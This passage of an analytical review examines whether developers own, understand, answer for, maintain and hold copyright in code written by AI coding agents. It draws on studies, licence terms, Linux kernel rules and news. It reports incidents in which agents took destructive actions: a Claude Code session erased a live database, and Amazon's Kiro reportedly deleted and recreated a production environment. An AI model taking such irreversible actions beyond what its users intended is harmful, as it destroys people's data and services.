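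The ChatGPT group earned higher marks for their code than the Google group, 89% compared with 69%, but remembered less about it. When they answered questions without seeing their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Immediately after the session, 14 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 in the Google group.

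These results fit the theory that a sense of ownership comes partly from investment and knowledge. The ChatGPT group spent an average of 16.4 minutes on the problems, compared with 24.1 for the Google group. Within the ChatGPT group, 15 people pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted ChatGPT's solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. This difference may explain why the group's estimates of how much of the code was their own varied widely. Bergh and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of user, so the experiment shows that access to ChatGPT lowered participants' sense of ownership, but not whether writing some of the code themselves helped preserve it.

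### Students whose agents wrote the specification and the code

Most of these participants used chat assistants or code completion. In *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), students used coding agents to build whole applications, which is much closer to what a developer does when delegating a login page. Eighteen pairs in a university course had one week to publish an application of their choice, with a target of at least 100,000 lines of code. Most used Claude Code, and many used Codex or other agents. The instructors asked for a dated specification of each part before its code, because a specification is supposed to keep the human in charge of what the agent builds.

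The agent often wrote the specification too. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, and one student's entire request was "you can write the spec". Only a third of the students later agreed that the specification was truly theirs.

Thirty-three of the 36 students answered a survey about their projects. On average, they scored 3.29 out of 5 for ownership of the code and 2.71 for knowledge of it. While 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, 48% disagreed. Yet 52% said that it reflected their own ideas, and the same share said they had made the main decisions in it.

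The students made the same distinction in their estimates, where the median student claimed 50% of the project's ideas but only 20% of its code. "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer," one wrote, adding that they couldn't call the result totally theirs. This division of labour is consistent with the view that developers keep the important decisions.

It is less clear that the students had designed the software. One said the code felt like theirs because they had the ideas, chose the technologies and guided the AI. This student claimed to have contributed 70% of the ideas and none of the code, and had not read any of the code. The agent had committed every specification in the project, so the documents meant to record the student's ideas were also the agent's work. The student may well have given the agent good ideas in conversation, but their feeling that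 they designed the software is weak evidence that they did.

Some students accepted responsibility for code they couldn't change themselves. About 52% felt responsible for the code's defects, but six of those 17 students said they couldn't change the code without the agent. Among all the students, 55% said the same, and 58% said they couldn't explain any part of the code to a colleague.

These students had an unusual task. Some said that the size target and the deadline kept them from reviewing the code, and the three teams that reached the target did so with generated code that their applications never used. The students also answered the survey for their own instructor. Most importantly, Pinto and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without agents, so we can't tell from the score of 3.29 how much the agents reduced the students' sense of ownership. A pair of students who inherited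 a large application from another team might score just as low.

### Feeling, knowledge and duty compared

The table arranges the main results by what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Study and AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the code is "mine" | Seo and colleagues; coding assistant | Fell at each higher level of autonomy |
| Share of the code claimed as one's own | Bergh and colleagues; chat assistant | 44.6% with AI, 80.8% without |
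| Ownership of the code, out of 5 | Pinto and colleagues; agents | 3.29, with no comparison group |
| Correct answers about one's code, with the code in view | Martin-Lopez and colleagues; Copilot and chat assistants | Median of 87.5% with AI, 100% without |
| Correct answers from memory | Bergh and colleagues; chat assistant | 41% with AI, 53% without |
| Self-rated knowledge, out of 5 | Pinto and colleagues; agents | 2.71, with no comparison group |
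| Sense of responsibility | Seo and colleagues; coding assistant | Lower at medium and high autonomy |
| Sense of responsibility for a text | Rose and colleagues; writing assistant | Lower with AI |
| Willingness to accept accountability | Seo and colleagues; coding assistant | Steady at all levels |

Felt ownership dropped in every comparison, and by a lot among the students Bergh and colleagues tested. Knowledge dropped too, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the task and the test. Someone who can look at her code may work out an answer she couldn't give from memory, so the 6-point fall in one experiment and the 12-point fall in the other measure different things. Only accepted accountability held steady, and that result comes from a single study.

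A fall in developers' sense of ownership may also be accurate. If ChatGPT wrote most of a student's program, it would be odd for the student to claim 80% of it. The fall is more worrying if it comes with less knowledge or care, because a developer could then have to deal with a broken login page that they are ill-equipped to fix.

The reverse case could be worse, because a developer who strongly feels that a page is hers may assume she understands it and see no reason to check. In 14 of the pairs that Pinto and colleagues studied, both students answered the survey and one had made more commits, which means this student had driven the agent more. In ten of these pairs, that student also reported higher ownership of the code. The median ownership score was 3.64 for those who drove more and 2.71 for their partners, but the researchers found no significant difference in how well the two groups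 knew the code.

### Whether reading or deciding protects ownership

Developers who want to keep a sense of ownership are often told to read what the agent writes. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, accepts that engineers can own AI-assisted code if they review it carefully and understand it. But it warns that the speed of AI creates pressure to ship code faster than anyone can review it, making review a formality.

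The student data offer some support for reading the agent's code. The median student in Pinto and colleagues' course read 30% of it before committing it. Students who read more tended to report more ownership of the code (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match) and more knowledge of it (0.35). Both correlations are moderate, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. They tested 36 correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two could easily have looked significant by chance.

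Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that reading the code made students feel ownership. Students who already felt that a project was theirs may have been more interested in reading its code. More confident programmers may also have read more because they could follow the code. Confidence in programming had an even stronger correlation with ownership (0.57) and knowledge (0.60).

Making the decisions may protect developers' feeling of ownership more than their knowledge of the code. Students who claimed a larger share of the ideas reported somewhat more ownership of the code (0.37), but the link with knowledge was weaker (0.22) and not statistically significant. This makes sense because a developer can decide that customers should sign in with an emailed link without learning how the page creates one. Making decisions doesn't guarantee a feeling of ownership, though, since five students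 agreed that the code reflected their ideas but disagreed that it was truly theirs.

Making decisions can still teach a developer what her program does, if not how it works. In the Aporia experiment, people described their programs more accurately after answering an agent's questions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the tool, though the tool's tests may also have helped. The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show whether people felt more ownership of their programs.

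Reworking the code may also help developers feel that it is theirs. *Exploring Emerging Norms of AI Disclosure in Programming Education* (2026) asks whether merely verifying AI-generated code makes it one's own, and examines how the AI's autonomy and the student's effort to refine its output affect judgements about credit. According to Pinto and colleagues' summary of this research, ownership depends on how much students refine the AI's output. But judging who deserves credit for a program isn't quite the same as feeling that it is yours.

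The most direct evidence about investment comes from research on writing. Pinto and colleagues cite work by Joshi and Vogel, who found that writing with AI lowered psychological ownership but that longer prompts could lessen this effect. If the same is true of code, a developer who writes a page of requirements for her login system may feel more ownership than one who types a four-word prompt, even if the agent writes all the code in both cases. She would also have made more of the decisions, so it would be hard to tell whether the effort or the decisions had increased her sense of ownership.

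No experiment covered here assigned some developers to read an agent's code and others only to make the main decisions about it. For now, reading the code seems the better choice for a developer who wants to understand it, since knowledge was linked to reading but not clearly to having the ideas or directing the agent. The evidence doesn't favour either approach for a developer who mainly wants to feel that the code is hers.

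### Working professionals

Students who hand in an application after a week have little reason to get to know it. A professional may work on the same login system for years, so her sense of ownership could change in ways that a short experiment can't capture.

The closest long-term study is *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. 95 people answered both times. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Some of their effort had moved to what the study calls supervisory engineering work, which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Participants consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate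 without interruption and the mental effort tasks took.

These changes could weaken engineers' sense of ownership, because they were putting less of themselves into writing code. They could also strengthen it, because directing and correcting an AI gives an engineer control. The study can't show whether either happened, because it reports on time spent on tasks, productivity and experience, but not on whether engineers felt the code was their own. Its surveys also ended in April 2025, only a few months after the launch of Claude Code.

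Professionals seem to care about ownership when researchers let them choose what to discuss. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about how to judge the effects of GitHub Copilot. They identified six factors, including ownership of work, which they classed as long-term. They also published 2,989 developers' answers to survey questions about satisfaction with Copilot and time saved. Those two measures can't show how many developers had lost any sense of ownership, so a company that tracked only them wouldn't notice such a loss.

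Other interviews suggest that the feeling matters to some professionals' identity. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that AI changed what gave practitioners a sense of authorship, craftsmanship and professional pride. One participant asked of AI-assisted work, "Can I stand behind it once it has made it?" The question concerns accountability as well as pride, and is hard to answer for a developer who has merged a page she can't explain.

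Not everyone feels this as a loss. The experienced developers that Huang and colleagues studied generally enjoyed working with agents as long as they stayed in control, which fits the idea that control is one source of ownership. But developers can enjoy the work without feeling that the code is theirs. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) discusses ways workplaces could ensure that engineers feel some authorship of work they produce with AI, but leaves open whether these would help people keep learning or turn into bureaucracy.

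No published study seems to have tracked professionals' sense of ownership of agent-written code over several months. Under the theory, that sense could strengthen or weaken. A developer who barely read the code for her login page when she merged it in March might spend the summer fixing and extending it herself, and by September know it well and think of it as hers. If she has the agent make all those changes, she may know the code no better than when she merged it.

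## Who answers for, maintains and legally owns the software

Whether a developer feels that a login page is hers doesn't determine who has to act when it locks out every customer, who will be able to change it next year, or who can stop a competitor from copying it.

### Producing a fault, missing it and repairing it

Camargo gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks a model for a new feature in an enrolment system, and the model writes an instruction to divide one by zero. The developer reads the diff without paying close attention and approves it. When the program reaches that line, it fails, and a student can't enrol.

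The model produced the fault, and in Camargo's view the developer's approval doesn't change that. Who should have caught it is a separate question, because the developer had a chance to, but so did the people who wrote the tests and set up the release process. Someone also has to get the student enrolled, and that duty may fall on an operations team that has never seen the code. Calling the program a joint creation of the developer and the model doesn't settle any of these questions. Camargo argues that to hold somebody responsible, an investigator needs to find a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two.

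A division by zero is an easy case because everyone agrees it's a mistake. Suppose instead that a login page keeps a customer signed in for thirty days on a library computer, and a stranger gets into the account. The code does what the agent wrote it to do. The developer may have had a duty to check the diff for errors, but perhaps nobody had the job of deciding how long sessions should last. A team can't assign a decision it doesn't know about, so when an agent makes an architectural choice that nobody notices, there may be nobody clearly accountable for it.

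People may also blame whoever was nearest when an automated system failed, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the plane to a crew with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

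A developer who approves agents' work could end up in a similar position. If her employer expects her to merge forty pull requests a day, she has the authority to reject any of them but not the time to read them. After an outage, the record shows that she approved the change but not how little time she had to review it. Even with time to read it, she might have missed the fault, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often did.

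But some people who get the blame deserve much of it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes what happened when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live site's database, which held years of course data. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". By letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

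Grigorev was free to keep those checks, so he wasn't in a moral crumple zone. He also accepted responsibility after a real failure, which the experiments on accountability didn't test, but one engineer's response can't show what most people would do.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

Blame is harder to agree on when the company investigating a failure also sells the agent. In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending went down in one region. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

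Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. An AWS spokesperson added that users decide which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks before acting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

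These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The misconfigured role would explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro carried out the deletion. Whoever set the role and whoever let the agent work unsupervised could have prevented it, and AWS had to restore the service.

"User error" puts the blame on individuals, but part of Amazon's remedy was organisational, a requirement for peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. Before the outage, the agents had an operator's permissions and worked without such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. If a second reviewer would have stopped the deletion, the people who designed the process share responsibility with the engineers who used it. That doesn't prove the engineers were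 in a moral crumple zone, because an engineer who gave the agent too much access had real control, and it isn't publicly clear who configured the role. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has an interest in clearing a product it sells.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". But in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

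In that incident, nobody had updated the wiki, the agent relied on it, the engineer relied on the agent, and by Amazon's own account its systems let the error spread further than it should have. If any one of these had not happened, customers might not have noticed a problem. Calling the engineer's error the cause is therefore partly a judgement about who should have been more careful.

According to a CNBC report that Nolan cites, Amazon's internal documents originally attributed some of the trend in incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, though Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. Such a rule would make clear who was accountable, but the senior engineers would need enough time to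 read what they approved.

### Toolmakers' terms and Linux's rules

Companies that make coding agents try to define their own responsibility in advance. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. The providers generally give users the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for checking and using it.

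GitHub's terms make users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use the service at their own risk, and the company's total liability is capped at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims. Some business customers get better protection. OpenAI promises enterprises some protection against claims over its models' output, unless the customer turned off or ignored relevant safety features.

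Treude's main criticism is that these terms treat delegating to an agent as another way of using a tool, so a developer has the same responsibility whether she accepted one suggested line or let an agent work all night. Treude thinks this made sense when AI was a sophisticated autocomplete, but fits less well now that agents plan and carry out changes with little supervision. One of Treude's proposals is to record separately who is responsible for starting an action, approving a plan, executing a change and merging it.

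Toolmakers have a reasonable argument for putting responsibility on users. Anthropic can't know whether thirty-day sessions suit a particular website's customers, but the developer can find out. She would also have less reason to check the work if she could pass every loss to Anthropic. The argument is weaker for faults that a careful developer would probably miss, especially when the toolmaker encourages her to supervise less.

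The terms also cover only the relationship between the toolmaker and its customer, so they don't determine whether the developer, her reviewer or her employer has to answer to people who can't sign in. Many developers don't know what they have agreed to. *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 574 open-source developers. Of those who used AI in their work, 11% said they always read a tool's terms in full, and 26% said they never read or skimmed them.

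A software project can set stricter rules for its own contributors. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a change to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the project's licence, and take full responsibility for it. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. An agent that finds and fixes a bug must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy released with Linux 7.0 also asked contributors to label AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" tag.

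This resembles the toolmakers' terms, because a human takes all the responsibility. But the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* goes further and requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. They should disclose which parts a tool wrote and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, include the prompts. Maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, can ask a contributor to explain the code in more detail, and can reject it without a close review if the contributor doesn't understand it.

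A developer who typed four words and submitted whatever came back would break this rule even if the code were flawless. The rule therefore connects accountability to knowledge, unlike the toolmakers' terms. Companies may find the rule hard to copy because their employees may have deadlines, whereas a volunteer can usually wait until she understands her patch. An employer that adopted the kernel's rule without giving engineers time to read the code would start to create a moral crumple zone, in which they are accountable for code they couldn't control.

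### Whether anyone can maintain the code

Someone who takes responsibility for a login page doesn't help its customers much if they can't repair it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers' main product is a "theory" of the program rather than its text. He meant an understanding of how the program relates to the world it serves and why each part is the way it is. People who have this theory can see how to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur doubted that documentation could ever fully convey the theory.

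One of Naur's examples was a team that had to extend a compiler written by another team. Although the new team had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team, they often proposed additions that made no use of what the design could already do and would have spoiled its simplicity. The original team spotted these problems immediately and found simple solutions within the existing structure. In Naur's view, a program dies when the people who hold its theory disperse, even if it still runs.

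If an agent writes a login page and the developer merges it without reading it, the page could work for years without anyone ever having understood how it works or why it was written that way. This is close to the loss of understanding that Storey calls cognitive debt.

Knowledge of this kind can matter as soon as the code is finished. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the live database. CodeRabbit sells code review, so Loker has an interest in telling such stories. Still, this one fits Naur's argument, because a reviewer who knew only the new code might have missed the problem.

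Developers might not need to understand the code if agents can maintain it. *Who Finishes the Job?* offers some evidence on this. It followed 6,774 pull requests by five coding agents that popular open-source projects merged between December 2024 and July 2025, along with 5,044 by humans. The researchers looked for pull requests merged within the next 30 days that fixed a specific fault in the original change. They used a language model to identify most of these fixes, after comparing its judgements with those of human annotators.

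Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of humans' needed such a fix. Within projects that had both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The study could have missed repairs that took longer than a month or involved different files.

Agents also opened most of the fixes to their own changes. The agent that wrote the change opened 69.6%, humans opened 27.4%, and a different agent opened the rest. Humans opened 38% of the fixes to Codex's changes but only 5% of those to Copilot's. They opened 89% of the fixes to changes written by humans.

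These figures don't show that agents maintain software without help. For example, a person may have noticed that a login page was broken, worked out why, and told the agent what to repair. The study also cites Sawada and colleagues, who followed 508 agent-generated files and found that humans made 83% of the commits. That count covers all changes, not only repairs, so people may still do much of the later work and come to understand the code by doing it.

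*Who Finishes the Job?* identifies a longer-term problem if agents both write and repair the code. When people abandon code, experienced colleagues can often take it over because they learned about it while the owner was still active. When an agent repairs its own work, no colleague learns the code this way, and the agent's maker may retire the model.

A newer agent could read the code far faster than a person. Naur wrote about human programmers, and how much of a program's theory a model can reconstruct is an open question, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If the developer limited sessions to one day because her customers share computers, and never wrote this down, a later agent asked to reduce the number of sign-ins might extend sessions to thirty days.

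*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tests whether other people find AI-assisted code harder to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and had to develop it further without AI.

The new participants worked slightly faster on code written with AI than on code written without it, and the code they produced scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, a measure that penalises structures known to make code hard to understand. Neither difference was statistically significant overall, but the improvement in CodeHealth was significant when the original author regularly used AI. Borg and colleagues concluded that the code itself showed no warning signs of being harder to maintain. Borg works for CodeScene,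 which produces CodeHealth, but the researchers also timed the work and had registered their plans in advance.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance necessarily produces code other people can't work with. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because the experiment took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used code completion and chat, and no one gave an agent the whole task. The experiment also didn't test Naur's concern, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code and so lacked its theory, whether or not its author had used AI. To test whether developers understand their programs less when they delegate the work, researchers would need to ask the original developers to change their own programs a few months later. Borg and colleagues recommend studying cognitive debt next for much the same reason.

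Maintenance can also fall on people who had no part in delegating the work. A London engineer told Nolan that much of what less technical staff had built with AI broke often, and that someone on a far higher salary had to repair it. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of juniors. The juniors may have had less to fix or noticed less of what needed fixing.

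### Who owns the copyright

Copyright is the main form of legal ownership in software. Stalnaker and colleagues explain that in the United States it generally protects code that is an original work of authorship. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work. If an employee writes a login page as part of her job, her employer normally owns the copyright.

It's less clear that anyone owns the copyright when an agent writes the page. A January 2025 report by the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the generative AI systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to make her its author. She needs to have determined enough of the expressive elements herself. She can still claim copyright in her own work if it remains perceptible in the output, and in her creative changes to the output or arrangement of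 it.

The Office illustrated this with a picture that an AI system had made from a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper, which nobody had requested. The Office also wasn't persuaded that people gain control by revising their prompts many times. It compared repeated revision to rolling the dice again, since the person still doesn't control how the system turns each prompt into a picture.

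Courts have mostly dealt with the easier question of whether a work can be copyrighted without a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Since Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, the appeals court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The artist Jason Allen raised that question more directly in a lawsuit he filed in Colorado in 2024. Allen says he used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

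Those cases concern pictures, and the Office says each work has to be judged on its facts. Still, the reasoning fits "add a login page" quite well, because the developer's four words specify even less about the code than the cat prompt did about the picture. A ten-page specification might be protected as a piece of writing, but under the Office's approach it wouldn't automatically make her the author of the code.

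The toolmakers' contracts don't solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the user their rights in the output, but Treude quotes the qualification "if any" from both sets of terms. A company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist, so the developer can't be sure that she can stop a competitor from copying her login page, even though Anthropic won't claim it under those terms.

She could still keep the code secret or restrict its use by contract, which may be enough for a page whose code mostly stays on her server. The gap in copyright protection matters more for a business that distributes its code, and for open-source projects, whose licences depend heavily on copyright.

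Parts of the code may also belong to someone else. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit filed in 2022, programmers allege that Copilot produces near-identical copies of their open-source code without following the code's licences. If an agent copied code this way into the login page, an assignment of rights from the toolmaker wouldn't remove the original programmer's rights, and the terms that Treude examined could leave the developer to deal with the claim.

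Developers disagree about who should own AI-generated code. Stalnaker and colleagues asked the 554 survey respondents who were familiar with AI tools, and let them choose more than one answer. The most common answer was no one (44%), followed by the person who wrote the prompt or their employer (36%), the people whose work trained the model (28%) and the company that made the model (9%). Three-quarters were confident or very confident in their answers, although only 12% of everyone surveyed had any formal training in copyright or the legal side of these tools.

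Some who thought the prompter should own the code compared AI to a carpenter's automated cutting machine, whose maker has no claim to the furniture. Others pointed to the work done after the prompt. One said that AI usually produced an incorrect outline that they then had to correct and test, so the result should count as a new creative work. Another thought ownership would become more complicated if models could write large amounts of code that needed no editing, but doubted that they were good enough. Agents now often write such code, which considerably weakens the argument based on editing.

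Companies may also struggle to prove what their employees contributed. The Copyright Office expects applicants registering a work to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. Yet of the 445 respondents whose organisations allowed at least some use of AI, only 19% knew of any process for documenting that use.

### Authorship and design

The legal test for authorship resembles the question of whether the developer designed the login page. In both cases, making the request isn't enough if it leaves the relevant choices to the machine. Approving the result isn't enough either, and the Copyright Office rejects the idea that a person becomes the author of an output by adopting it. A developer can also be the author of one file in a program and not the next, just as she might have designed the sign-in method but not the session length.

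But copyright protects expression, and most design choices in software aren't expression. US law excludes ideas, procedures, systems and methods of operation from protection, even when a person wrote every line. If the developer compares passwords with emailed links, thinks about her customers and chooses the links, she still can't own the idea of signing in by email. If an agent writes all the code, she may have no copyright in the page even though she made every important decision about it.

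A developer could also hold copyright in code without having made all its design choices. If she rewrote the agent's code by hand, with her own structure and names, she could get copyright in the parts that are original enough. But if she copied the thirty-day session limit without noticing it, she wouldn't have designed that limit, because a design choice requires a reason. Copyright doesn't require a reason for each choice, and a US court suggested in 1951 that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might produce a variation distinctive enough to claim as their own.

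| What the developer does | Did she make a design choice about session length? | Does she probably have copyright in the session code? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires one-day sessions because customers share computers; the agent writes the code | Yes | No |
| Approves the agent's thirty-day sessions without noticing them | No | No |
| Rewrites the agent's code in her own way but copies the thirty-day limit unnoticed | No | Yes, in what she rewrote, if it is original enough |
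| Chooses one-day sessions and writes the code herself | Yes | Yes, if it is original enough |

The answers in the last column are only probable, because much code leaves little room for originality. One respondent told Stalnaker and colleagues that there are only so many ways to write a given function. Even a developer who wrote a short session check by hand might therefore have no copyright in it.
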